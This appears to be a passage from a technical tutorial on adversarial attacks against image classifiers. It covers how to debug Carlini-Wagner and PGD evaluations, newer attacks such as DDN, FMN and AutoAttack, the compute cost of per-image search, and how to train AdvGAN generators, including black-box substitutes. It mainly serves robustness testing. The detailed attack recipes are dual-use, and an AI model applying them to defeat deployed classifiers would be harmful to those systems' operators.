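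The tester makes two checks before running the attack. The first is to compute the gradient for a few images and look for zeros or errors. The second is to measure the loss at 100 random points very close to each image. If the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably too noisy to follow, and the tester should average it over many random samples. On a k-winners-take-all network, the original PGD test gave a robust accuracy of 67%. Averaging the gradient, taking more steps and returning the best image found lowered it to 9%.

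To check whether an attack ran for enough steps, Pintor and colleagues track the lowest loss so far and raise a warning if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total decrease. One defence that combines several networks had a robust accuracy of 48% under 10 steps of PGD and 0% under 100. With C&W, the tester should apply the doubling test to the distance as well as the success rate, because an image may cross the boundary early and spend the rest of the search only moving closer to the original. Random starting points can also help, and Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten.

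The third problem is a bad range for c. The range may be too low if the attack fails even at the largest value, since a larger one might have succeeded. It may be too high if the attack succeeds at the smallest value, since a smaller one might have given a closer example. A tester can detect both problems by recording the value chosen for each image. Adversarially trained networks often need larger constants, so a range that is too low for them makes them look more robust than they are.

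Returning the last image instead of the best one is especially risky for C&W because its search repeatedly crosses the decision boundary. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, PGD had found and then discarded a successful example for 23% of the images. AttackBench can't detect the error because its software saves the best example itself, so a library with a good score may still return a worse image than the best it found.

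If the C&W attack is given probabilities instead of logits, its loss becomes a difference of probabilities, which succeeded on only 44% of Carlini and Wagner's MNIST instances. If κ is also 1 or more, the attack can't reach its goal, since one probability can't exceed another by more than 1. Carlini's L2 code would then record a failure on every image. The softmax can weaken other attacks too. When Pintor and colleagues switched PGD from the softmax outputs of a defensively distilled network to its logits, the network's robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%.

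If the inputs are scaled wrongly, the search for c can run out of tries before it gets close to the smallest value that works. Suppose the attack works on pixel values from 0 to 255, and the network divides them by 255. Squared distances are then 255², or 65,025, times larger, so c must be too. In the two-pixel example from earlier, the smallest c that works rises from 0.05 to about 3,250. Carlini's L2 code would first succeed on the eighth of its nine tries, at 10,000, which leaves one try to look for a smaller value.

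A different scaling error gives the network inputs in a different range from its training data. This lowers the network's accuracy, and the tester wrongly counts the extra mistakes as successes for the attack. The tester can catch this error by passing unmodified images through the attack code and comparing the network's accuracy with its usual level. Many networks also subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, so their inputs no longer lie between 0 and 1. Making this conversion the first layer of the network lets the attack work on ordinary pixel values and keeps the distances comparable with those in other papers.

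Two further tests can catch mistakes that are not in the table. One runs the same code on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner's mean L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.33 for random targets, and a result several times larger on a similar network would suggest a fault in the attack. The other runs an attack that uses no gradients. Carlini and colleagues say it should almost never succeed on an image where the gradient-based attack fails. If it often does, the gradients are probably misleading.

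Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which finds known kinds of faults but can't show that a program has none.

### Newer attacks

Carlini and colleagues still recommended C&W in 2019 as the starting point for L2 attacks. Evaluators now have several faster options.

Decoupling direction and norm (DDN), the L2 attack from the earlier ImageNet comparison, does not use the constant c. At each step it moves the perturbation in the direction of the gradient, then shortens it by a few per cent if the current image is adversarial or lengthens it by a few per cent if it is not.

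The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to the L0, L1 and L∞ distances. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the loss by the size of the gradient. It then adjusts the allowed distance up or down as DDN does, in steps that shrink over time.

Croce and Hein designed APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The user chooses ε, the loss and the number of steps. To estimate the smallest perturbation that fools the model, Cinà and colleagues ran APGD at ten values of ε per image.

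AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks at a fixed ε. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). FAB searches for the nearest boundary, and Square Attack tries random changes to square patches without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four.

DDN and FMN can replace C&W because they also give a distance for each image. Their advantage on ordinary networks is small. DDN scored 98.0 on the undefended network and 96.6 on the strongly defended one, compared with 96.0 and 95.5 for the best versions of C&W. The gap was much larger on a network trained so that its robustness could be proved mathematically, where DDN scored 88.7 and the best version of C&W scored 60.3.

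Newer attacks also depend on their settings. On CIFAR-10, ART's L1 version of APGD scored about 26, against 90.9 for the original code. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the passes before the search could reach small values of ε. On ImageNet, the original code for the L2 version scored 36.2 and AdvLib's scored 95.9. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss.

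Pintor and colleagues' tests on four defences show that neither loss is reliable on its own. The figures are robust accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Attack repaired by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Detector that tests nearby perturbations | 3% | 68% | 1% |
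| Extra class for rejected images | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Running both losses, as AutoAttack does, would have exposed three of these defences. On k-winners-take-all, the better loss still left 28% robust accuracy, about three times the figure for the repaired attack, so AutoAttack doesn't remove the need for an adaptive attack. AutoAttack now warns users about randomness and zero gradients. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers that uses AutoAttack, flags an entry if its robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks.

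For L2 distances, a sensible test is to run DDN or FMN alongside a good version of C&W and keep the smallest distance any of them finds for each image. Cinà and colleagues found no attack that was best on every image, and they also suggest combining several attacks.

### How recent papers use the C&W attack

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 treat C&W very differently, though three are too few to show what is typical. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) describe C&W as stronger and more computationally demanding than FGSM, but they run only PGD. They test it on LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two vision-language models that answer written questions about images.

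Paul and Zuzak (2026) did run C&W in *AdvScan*, to test a system that detects adversarial inputs from a microcontroller's power consumption. Across 318,400 inputs, the detector missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. They ran C&W at ten fixed values of c from 0.1 to 1.0, which would fail the check on the range for c. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, one of the datasets used in *AdvScan*, the attack went from rarely succeeding to always succeeding across this range, so some of the *AdvScan* runs may have failed, while others may have produced nearly identical images.

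In a second test, Paul and Zuzak lowered c until the detector stopped flagging images, but they never found an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector. However, c is not a perturbation budget, and lowering it below the smallest value that works makes the attack fail. An attack aimed at the classifier and the detector together might therefore still succeed.

The third paper, *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changes the loss. It tests whether vision-language models become easier to disrupt when they crop an image as part of their reasoning. These models answer in free text and have no fixed list of class logits, so the C&W margin doesn't apply directly. The paper replaces the margin with the difference between the model's internal representations of the original and changed images. The attack doesn't test for success, uses five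 values of c set by hand, and returns the last image, so it would fail several of the checks.

The printed algorithm also can't work as an attack. It minimises the difference between the two images' representations plus the squared distance between the images, and both are zero when the image is unchanged. An attack would have to increase the difference between the representations. The code presumably did this, since one model's accuracy on scanned receipts fell from 10% to 0.4%.

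The five severity levels are also a problem, because the strongest may change the image less than the weakest. The weakest takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and the strongest takes 500 steps at 0.0001. Adam usually moves a variable by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a mid-grey pixel could change by about 13 of 255 levels at the weakest setting but only about 6 at the strongest. On a set of bird photographs, LLaVA's accuracy under this attack rose from 58% to 66%, but Xu and colleagues list this in another table as a drop of 13.8%. Every accuracy for that dataset is a multiple of 2%, which suggests it has about 50 questions, so the rise may come from just four answers.

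## What a search per image costs and how a trained network avoids it

The C&W attack runs a new search for every image, and each search takes many steps. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, which is 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target class, or 1.8 million for all nine wrong classes of an MNIST digit. Usually 1,000 steps were enough, but that still requires 20,000 gradient computations per target.

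### How long the attack takes

Carlini and Wagner reported rough ratios instead of exact running times, because only some of the attacks were written to run in parallel and they thought an unfair comparison would be worse than none. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised version of JSMA. No attack took more than a few minutes on any image. The L2 code can attack hundreds of images at once on a graphics card, which made it 10 to 100 times faster.

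*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* reports times for the untargeted L2 attack on 1,000 images per dataset, using one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The attack used nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each, but early stopping kept the total well below 90,000 steps.

| | Average steps | Time for 1,000 images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
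| MNIST | 54,007 | 14 minutes | 0.86 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 30 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 35 hours | 128 seconds |

The attack needed the fewest steps on ImageNet but took by far the longest there, because computing each gradient took about 6 milliseconds per image on Inception v3, 120 times as long as on the small CIFAR-10 network.

The times per image are averages over batches, so an attacker with a single image would wait longer than the average. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one image cannot run in parallel. At one millisecond per step, 36,000 steps take 36 seconds.

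### When the cost matters

Someone checking one model on 1,000 small images can wait half an hour, and an attacker who needs one adversarial example can wait a few minutes. Running time starts to matter with larger test sets. Cinà and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. At the speeds in the table, the full C&W attack would take about five hours per network on the first set and more than seven days on the second. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images towards 100 target classes each would take about 148 days.

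Adversarial training takes even more computation, because it needs new adversarial examples on every pass through the training data. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 25 hours with C&W. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* trained its defence with 30 such passes, using its own faster attack. Thirty passes with C&W would take a month, and longer on the network that paper trained, because the 25-hour estimate uses the speed measured on a much smaller network.

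The search is too slow for real-time use. Video at 30 frames per second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, which is enough for only 33 steps if each takes one millisecond.

### Training a network to predict the perturbation

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), who introduced AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, object that the search is slow and handles only one image at a time. A graphics card can run many searches in parallel, but no search uses results from another, so attacking 10,000 images does not make the next attack any faster.

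Amortised optimisation avoids this repetition by training a network to predict the answers. In accounting, to amortise a cost is to spread it out, and here the cost of training is spread over every image the network later handles. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the general method. For the L2 attack, write the objective for image x and perturbation δ as

J(δ, x) = ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).

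The per-image search minimises J over a separate δ for each image. The amortised version instead has a generator G with weights θ, which takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Training solves

minimise the average of J(G(xᵢ; θ), xᵢ) over θ,

where the average runs over a set of training images xᵢ.

In each training step, the generator outputs perturbations for a batch of images, the classifier computes the logits of the changed images, and backpropagation computes the gradient of J with respect to each perturbation. The search does the same calculation up to this point, but then adjusts the perturbations themselves. Training carries the gradient one stage further back, into the generator's weights, which all the images share. Amos points out that the ordinary search is a special case of this training, with one image and a "network" that outputs its own parameters.

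After training, the generator needs only one forward pass per image and no longer needs the classifier, which is why the attack counts as semi-whitebox. This can be much faster than a search for each image. In one of Amos's examples, unrelated to attacks, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to solve 1,024 problems that the Adam optimizer took about 8 seconds to solve equally well. These times exclude training.

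Another option is to run the C&W attack on many images and train a network to copy the resulting perturbations. That requires running the slow attack first, and a perturbation's closeness to the best one is a poor measure of whether it works. In the earlier two-pixel example, the best perturbation changes each pixel by 0.1. Changes of 0.09 and 0.11 are equally close to it, but 0.09 fails and 0.11 works. Copying is also unreliable when an image has several equally good perturbations, because their average may be useless. If +0.1 and −0.1 both work, a network trained to minimise squared error will output zero. Training on J directly avoids these problems.

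### Why separate searches set a lower limit

With the same images and the same c, the generator can never beat perfect separate searches on the total objective:

sum over i of (min over δ of J(δ, xᵢ)) ≤ min over θ of (sum over i of J(G(xᵢ; θ), xᵢ)).

For any weights θ, the generator outputs one particular perturbation for each image, so its objective on that image can't be lower than the minimum over all perturbations. Summing over the images preserves this inequality, and since it holds for every θ, it holds for the best one. The two totals are equal only if a single set of weights gives a best perturbation for every image. The inequality applies to the objective as a whole, so a generator may still have a higher success rate if it makes larger changes.

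In the two-pixel example, the logits are 4x₁ and 4x₂, and the image (0.6, 0.4) needs a change of d = 0.1 to each pixel. A second image, (0.55, 0.45), has logits of 2.2 and 1.8. Changing each pixel by d reduces its margin to 0.4 − 8d, so it needs d = 0.05. The table compares three ways of attacking both images with c = 0.1, again counting ties as successes.

| | d for (0.6, 0.4) | d for (0.55, 0.45) | Total objective |
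|---|---|---|---|
| Separate searches | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| One shared perturbation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| Generator with d = w · (x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

A single perturbation for both images must be large enough for the harder one, so it changes the easier one twice as much as necessary. A generator that takes the image as input can adjust the perturbation for each image. In this example, the generator has one weight, w, and training sets it to 0.5, which gives both images exactly the required change. The generator matches the results of the separate searches because the classifier is linear and the right d is a simple function of the image.

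### Limited capacity and new images

With a real classifier, the best perturbation is a much more complicated function of the image, and the generator may be too small to represent it. Amos finds that networks of this kind work best when the answer has at most thousands of dimensions and changes smoothly and predictably with the input. Perturbations for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are within that range, but one for Inception v3 has more than 268,000 values. Untargeted attacks are also difficult for the generator, because two nearly identical images can have different nearest wrong classes and therefore need very different perturbations.

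Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured what they call the amortisation gap, which is how much a shared network loses compared with optimising each example separately. They studied variational autoencoders, models that summarise an image in a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. One encoder network estimates those numbers for every image, but an optimiser can also find them separately for each image. On training images, the gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability) for MNIST, 4.22 for pictures of clothing and 37.5 for a simplified CIFAR-10. Enlarging the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units cut the gap to 1.11 for MNIST and 3.09 for clothing. In a separate MNIST experiment, an encoder with no hidden layers had a gap of 43.2.

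A larger network can also overfit its training images and do badly on new ones. Cremer and colleagues saw this when they gave the clothing model a larger encoder. On images outside the training set, it did much worse than a smaller encoder with a more flexible form of output, although the two models described the data about equally well. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for limiting the encoder's capacity to prevent overfitting. Both papers study autoencoders, so the sizes of the gaps don't measure pixel distances, but an attack generator faces the same trade-off.

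The two-pixel example shows how a generator can fail on new images. Suppose the generator receives only the first pixel and learns the rule d = x₁ − 0.5. This gives 0.1 and 0.05 for the two training images, which again matches the separate searches. For a new image, (0.6, 0.3), it outputs 0.1, but the attack fails because it needs 0.15. A separate search avoids this failure because it optimises on the image itself.

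An attacker can avoid relying on generalisation by training the generator on the images they want to attack. This is legitimate because an adversarial example is valid however the attacker finds it. But the attacker would have to train again for each new set of images, and the results would not show how well the generator works on images it hasn't seen.

### Why a generator can still win

The inequality holds for perfect searches, but a real search can get stuck before it reaches the lowest possible objective. Suppose that minimum is 0.02 for each of two images. The search reaches it for one image but stops at 0.30 for the other, for a total of 0.32. A generator that reaches 0.03 on both has a total of 0.06, which is worse than the ideal 0.04 but far better than the search.

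Amos suggests how a trained generator could succeed on an image where a gradient-based search fails. The search uses gradients from that image alone, so it makes little progress if they are nearly zero. The generator may still output a good perturbation because its weights were trained on similar images with useful gradients.

This is most plausible on a defended classifier that hides its gradients on some images but not others. If it hides them on all images, the generator can't learn either, and Amos expects this kind of training to work best where gradient descent already solves the individual problems. On the undefended networks that Carlini and Wagner tested, their search succeeded on every image, so a generator could at most equal its success rate. Amos also notes that amortised methods usually can't match the accuracy of standard solvers.

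### The break-even number of images

Let T be the time needed to train the generator, s the time per image for the search and g the time per image for the trained generator. The generator takes less time in total once the number of images exceeds

N = T / (s − g).

In practice g is negligible, since Xiao and colleagues report less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 images. The next table uses the measured C&W times and two hypothetical training times, on the assumption that everything runs on the same graphics card.

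| | Break-even after 1 hour of training | Break-even after 10 hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,200 images | 42,000 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 images | 20,000 images |
| ImageNet | 28 images | 280 images |

With one hour of training, the generator would be slower overall for a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and faster for the full test set of 10,000. A generator for large photographs may take much longer than ten hours to train, so the ImageNet figures may be too favourable. At 100 hours, the break-even point would be about 2,800 images.

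The number of images needed to make up for the training time also depends heavily on which search the generator replaces. DDN with 100 steps took 4.7 seconds for the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found slightly smaller perturbations on average than C&W. A generator that trains for one hour saves time over DDN only after about 770,000 images. Amos warns more generally that training often takes more computation than solving the original problems directly.

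The training time T covers one classifier and, for a simple targeted generator, one target class. Nine targets would need nine generators, but the search would also have to run nine times per image, so the break-even number of images stays the same. A new classifier requires another training run of length T. This complicates Xiao and colleagues' suggestion that a generator could speed up adversarial training, because the classifier changes throughout that process and the generator would have to keep training alongside it.

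### What the generator gives up

The search can choose a separate c for each image. On MNIST, the constants that C&W settled on ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Generator training normally uses one set of weights in its loss for all images, so the loss can be lowest when the generator fails on the hard ones. With c = 0.05 in the two-pixel example, separate searches succeed on both images, but the best shared perturbation stays at d = 0.05 and fails on (0.6, 0.4), because a larger d would add distance on both images and lower the loss on only one. Raising c to 0.1 fixes this but changes the easier image more than necessary.

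After a failure, the search also tries other values of c until one succeeds or none remain. A generator produces one perturbation per image, which may fail to fool the classifier or be much larger than necessary. Its failures are therefore weaker evidence of the classifier's robustness than failed searches are.

A tester who still has the classifier can recover much of the attack quality lost by using a generator. Amos recommends checking the network's answers and passing the bad ones to a standard solver. For an attack, the check takes one forward pass per image. If a generator succeeded on 95% of the CIFAR-10 test set, C&W would have to handle only the remaining 500 images, which would take about 15 minutes instead of five hours for the full set. This is enough to measure a success rate, but to measure the smallest distance, the tester would also have to run the search on the images where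 the generator succeeded, perhaps starting from its output to save steps.

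## Training AdvGAN with the Carlini-Wagner loss

AdvGAN uses three networks. The generator, G, takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x), which the attacker adds to the image to get x′ = x + G(x). The discriminator, D, scores how real an image looks. The classifier under attack outputs logits for x′. Its weights stay frozen, but gradients backpropagate through it to the generator, so the generator's training depends on how each pixel affects the logits.

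Xiao and colleagues modelled G and D on networks for image-to-image translation, which turn one picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. The generator in an ordinary generative adversarial network starts from random noise, but AdvGAN's generator receives only the image, so after training it always outputs the same perturbation for a given image.

### The three loss terms

Training minimises a loss with three terms, each averaged over a batch of images:

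total loss = attack loss + α · discriminator term + β · size penalty.

The user sets the weights α and β before training.

The attack loss for one image is the C&W loss for the target class t:

max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

The general formula in the AdvGAN paper allows any loss that could train a classifier, and the paper gives cross-entropy as the example. The C&W loss, with κ = 0, appears only in the implementation notes, so someone who coded AdvGAN from the general formula alone could easily build a different attack.

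The size penalty is

max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − b),

where ‖G(x)‖ is the L2 length of the perturbation and b is the norm allowance. A perturbation shorter than b costs nothing, and each unit of length beyond b costs β.

For the discriminator, the paper prints the logarithmic loss of ordinary generative adversarial networks, with x′ in place of an image made from noise. In their experiments, however, Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version from a method called LSGAN, because it trains more stably. In its standard form, D learns to output 1 for original images and 0 for perturbed ones by minimising

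average of (D(x) − 1)² + average of D(x′)².

The generator tries to raise the score of its own images and minimises

average of (D(x′) − 1)².

For the generator, the squared loss is steepest where the logarithmic loss goes flat, with a slope of size 2 at a score of 0. This helps only if D outputs an unrestricted score. Many discriminators end in a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the sigmoid is kept and D outputs 0.01, the slope with respect to the sigmoid's input is only about 0.02.

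Xiao and colleagues specify that D's real images come from the same class as the original image. This restriction is needed because D never compares x′ with x. For example, if the generator must make the classifier label 3s as 8s and D's real images include 8s, a perturbation that turns a 3 into a convincing 8 would both fool D and produce the target label. If the real images are all 3s, D penalises that perturbation. Xiao and colleagues do not explain how one generator can handle all ten digits under this rule, which would require either a discriminator for each class or one that receives the class as an input.

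### A batch of two images

Suppose a batch has two images, with κ = 0, b = 1.5 and illustrative weights α = 1 and β = 10. On the first perturbed image, the highest non-target logit exceeds the target logit by 3.0. On the second, the target logit is the highest by 1.2.

| | First image | Second image | Average | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 3.0 | −1.2 | | |
| Attack loss | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
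| Discriminator output | 0.4 | 0.7 | | |
| Discriminator term | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Length of perturbation | 2.0 | 1.2 | | |
| Size penalty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The total is 1.5 + 0.225 + 2.5 = 4.225. The second image adds nothing to the attack loss or the size penalty, so training only pushes it to look more real. If this moves the image back across the decision boundary, the attack loss becomes positive again and pushes it back out.

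On the first image, the attack loss and the size penalty conflict. Shortening the perturbation from 2.0 to 1.5 would remove a penalty of 5 (before averaging over the batch). If this raised the margin by less than 5, the total loss would fall, ignoring any change in the discriminator term. The generator would then learn to keep the perturbation within the allowance even though the attack on this image would fail.

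The code has to apply the cut-off at zero to each image before averaging. Averaging the two margins first would give 0.9 instead of 1.5, because the success on the second image would offset part of the failure on the first. Averaging the lengths first would give 1.6, so the average excess over the allowance would come out as 0.1 instead of 0.25. Another common mistake is to sum the attack loss over the batch while averaging the other terms. In a batch of 128 images, this gives the attack loss 128 times its intended weight, and changing the batch size then changes the balance between the terms.

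The loss alone does not show how often the attack works. An average attack loss of 1.5 could mean that every image has a margin of 1.5 and the attack fails on all of them. In the example, the average is 1.5 but the attack succeeds on one of the two images. A training log should therefore record the success rate separately.

### How the objective changes from the per-image search

| Per-image C&W search | AdvGAN |
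|---|---|
| C&W loss on one image | Same loss, averaged over a batch |
| Penalty on the squared L2 distance, however small | Penalty on the L2 length only above b |
| New search for c on each image | Fixed α and β for all images |
| No discriminator | Discriminator that scores how real x′ looks |
| tanh encoding keeps pixels valid | No equivalent in the paper's formulas |
| Keeps the closest success of many steps | One output per image |

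The search multiplies the C&W loss by c and adds the unweighted distance. AdvGAN instead multiplies the size penalty by β and leaves the C&W loss unweighted, so a large β has roughly the effect of a small c.

The two-pixel example from earlier shows what the allowance does. The image (0.6, 0.4) has a margin of 0.8 − 8d when each pixel changes by d, and the perturbation has length √2 · d. The attack succeeds at d = 0.1, a length of 0.141. Without the discriminator, the AdvGAN loss on this image is

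max(0.8 − 8d, 0) + β · max(0, √2 · d − b).

The margin falls by 5.66 for each unit of length. Three settings give three different results:

| b | β | Length at the minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | Fails with a margin of 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.141 | Succeeds, but exceeds the allowance |
| 0.2 | 10 | Anything from 0.141 to 0.2 | Succeeds |

With b = 0.1, the generator keeps the perturbation within the allowance only if β exceeds 5.66. With b = 0.2, the loss is zero for a range of lengths, so training may produce a perturbation 41% longer than necessary. The length of an AdvGAN perturbation is therefore a poor estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. AdvGAN behaves more like a fixed-budget attack, even though its attack loss comes from a minimum-norm attack.

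Xiao and colleagues do not give their values for α, β or b, so anyone reproducing the attack has to tune them. The L∞ limit they set on all examples, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 of 255 levels on CIFAR-10, narrows the range for b. A perturbation that changes every value by the full amount has an L2 length of 8.4 on MNIST and 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so a larger b would have no effect on perturbations within the L∞ limit. The C&W search needed average lengths of 1.76 and 0.33 for random targets on Carlini and Wagner's own networks, and a generator will usually need more. That suggests trying values of b between about 2 and 8 on MNIST and between about 0.4 and 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

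An L2 penalty does not enforce an L∞ limit, and the paper does not describe how its code did so. *Adversarial Attacks with AdvGAN and AdvRaLSGAN* (Karantonis, 2020), a public reimplementation, has a separate setting for the largest change to any pixel. The simplest method is to clip each entry of G(x) to the limit and then clip x′ to the valid pixel range. Clipping during training creates flat regions like those in the per-image search. But if the code clips only at test time, training rewards perturbations that the final attack cannot use.

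Karantonis's code also adds a third weight, on the attack loss. In principle, this gives the user no new choice, because the best solution depends only on the ratios between the three weights.

Loss-weight ratios that work for one classifier may not work for another. The logits of Carlini and Wagner's defensively distilled MNIST network were about 83 times as large as those of their undistilled one. If the margins in the two-image batch grew by that factor, the attack loss would be about 125, while the size penalty would still be 2.5. Training would then do little to keep the perturbation size within b, so the user would have to rescale the logits or choose new weights.

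### Logits, probabilities and the sign of κ

The AdvGAN paper does not specify whether its C&W loss takes logits or probabilities. Logits are the more natural reading, because Xiao and colleagues credit the loss to Carlini and Wagner, who used logits. However, the formula uses f(x′) for the classifier's output, and elsewhere the paper puts f(x) into a cross-entropy between the outputs of two models, which suggests probabilities. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses f for the softmax output and Z for the logits, so a reader used to that notation would take AdvGAN's formula for a difference of probabilities.

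Anyone who runs public AdvGAN code should print the loss inputs for a few images and check whether a softmax has been applied, as with the C&W attack. Reading the loss function may not be enough, because some classifiers end in a softmax layer.

Computing the attack term from a difference of probabilities instead of logits upsets the balance between the three loss terms. As in the per-image search, the gradient of this difference nearly vanishes on images that the classifier labels confidently. The gradients of the size penalty and the discriminator term don't shrink in the same way, so they can outweigh the attack term's gradient on those images.

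Removing the softmax before computing the attack loss corrects this imbalance. Adam does not, because it rescales the combined gradient of the three terms, which leaves their proportions the same.

Cross-entropy, the paper's example of an attack loss, would still produce a gradient for images whose attacks already succeed, as it does in the per-image search. At the margins in the two-image batch, its slopes would be 0.95 and 0.23 in size if only two classes have noticeable probability, whereas the C&W loss has slopes of 1 and 0. Part of each update would therefore go to the second image instead of the first. Xiao and colleagues do not report AdvGAN with cross-entropy, so their results do not show which loss trains the better generator.

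The paper also prints the cut-off in the C&W loss as κ, where Carlini and Wagner have −κ. Both the preprint and the published version contain this formula. It made no difference to the results, because κ was zero, but it matters to anyone who copies the formula and raises κ. With κ = 5, the two versions give:

| Logit margin | Original loss, cut off at −5 | Printed loss, cut off at 5 |
|---|---|---|
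| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| −2 | −2 | 5 |
| −7 | −5 | 5 |

The printed loss becomes flat once another class's lead falls to 5, so it gives the generator no gradient for the rest of the way to the boundary. For an image that starts with a margin of 3, it never provides a gradient. Raising κ should make the examples more confident, but with this loss it would make the attack fail more often.

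A user can test any implementation by passing it one image's logits with a margin of −2 and setting κ to 5. The correct loss is −2, but the printed formula gives 5. Code that omits κ and always cuts the loss off at zero gives 0.

### The training loop

Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN with Adam, using batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.001. One iteration of the usual procedure goes as follows.

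1. Draw a batch of images and use the generator to compute x′ for each.
2. Update D on the original and perturbed images, with the generator fixed.
3. Pass the perturbed images through D and the classifier and compute the total loss.
4. Update the generator, with D and the classifier fixed.

At this batch size, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images takes 469 iterations.

Step 2 updates D using only D's own loss, because neither the attack loss nor the size penalty depends on D. In the two-image batch, D gave the perturbed images scores of 0.4 and 0.7. If it gave the originals 0.9 and 0.8, its loss would be (0.01 + 0.04)/2 + (0.16 + 0.49)/2 = 0.35. A step that lowers this loss usually lowers the scores of the perturbed images, which raises the generator's discriminator term. The total loss may therefore not fall steadily even when training goes well.

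The paper does not state how many updates each network gets before training switches to the other. Karantonis's code lets users set both numbers. Extra updates for D make its feedback more accurate, but they can also make D reject generated examples so confidently that the generator cannot learn to fool it.

To keep the classifier fixed while the generator trains, the programmer should disable gradients only for the classifier's weights. If gradients are disabled for the whole classifier, the attack loss still appears in the log but has no effect on the generator. The classifier should also run in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout and prevents layers that track running averages of their inputs from updating them. If those averages change, the generator attacks a slightly different classifier from the one the user wants to test. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on unmodified images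 before and after training catches this error.

### What each term adds

Xiao and colleagues compared three versions of the loss on MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.3.

| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack loss + L2 length of the perturbation | 86.2% |
| Attack loss + penalty on length above b | 91.1% |
| Full AdvGAN loss, with the discriminator | 98.3% |

The first version resembles the objective Baluja and Fischer used earlier to train a generator, and penalises every perturbation, however small. Replacing this penalty with the allowance cut the failure rate from 13.8% to 8.9%. The improvement is plausible because the generator can use the whole allowance on difficult images without being penalised.

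The further improvement from the discriminator is more surprising, because adding a third loss term cannot lower the smallest possible sum of the other two on the training images. If the discriminator did raise the success rate from 91.1% to 98.3%, it must have made training easier or helped the generator work on new images.

Different weights could also explain part of the gain. The formulas for the two reduced versions contain no weights, so the size penalty apparently had a weight of 1 in each, while the full loss used unstated values of α and β. Xiao and colleagues report one success rate for each version and don't report repeated runs or the lengths of the resulting perturbations. The full version's 98.3% matches their main result for the network called model C, so they probably ran the comparison only on that network.

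The comparison supports including a discriminator when reproducing AdvGAN on MNIST, but it is weak evidence that a discriminator makes generator attacks stronger in general. A fairer test would tune the weights separately for each version and repeat the training from several random starting points.

### Attacking a classifier without its weights

This procedure needs the classifier's gradients, which are unavailable for a black-box classifier, so Xiao and colleagues train the generator on a substitute model instead. They call the substitute a distilled model because it learns from another network's outputs. Unlike defensive distillation, this distillation is not meant to make a network robust.

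The simpler version uses a fixed substitute. The attacker submits ordinary images to the black-box classifier, records its outputs, and trains the substitute to match them, using cross-entropy as the loss. These images come from all classes, unlike the images used to train the discriminator. The attacker then freezes the substitute and trains the generator on it.

This works badly if the substitute copies the black-box classifier only on ordinary images. The generator produces images unlike those the substitute was trained on, and the two models may disagree on them. In the two-pixel example, suppose the black-box margin for the image (0.6, 0.4) is 0.8 − 8d and the substitute's is 0.8 − 16d. The models agree on the original image, where d = 0. But a generator trained on the substitute can stop at d = 0.05, where the substitute's margin is 0. The black-box margin there is still 0.4, so the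 attack fails.

The dynamic version corrects such errors during training by repeating two steps.

1. Train the generator and the discriminator against the current substitute, starting from their previous weights.
2. Submit the new perturbed images to the black-box classifier, then update the substitute on these outputs and the outputs for the original images.

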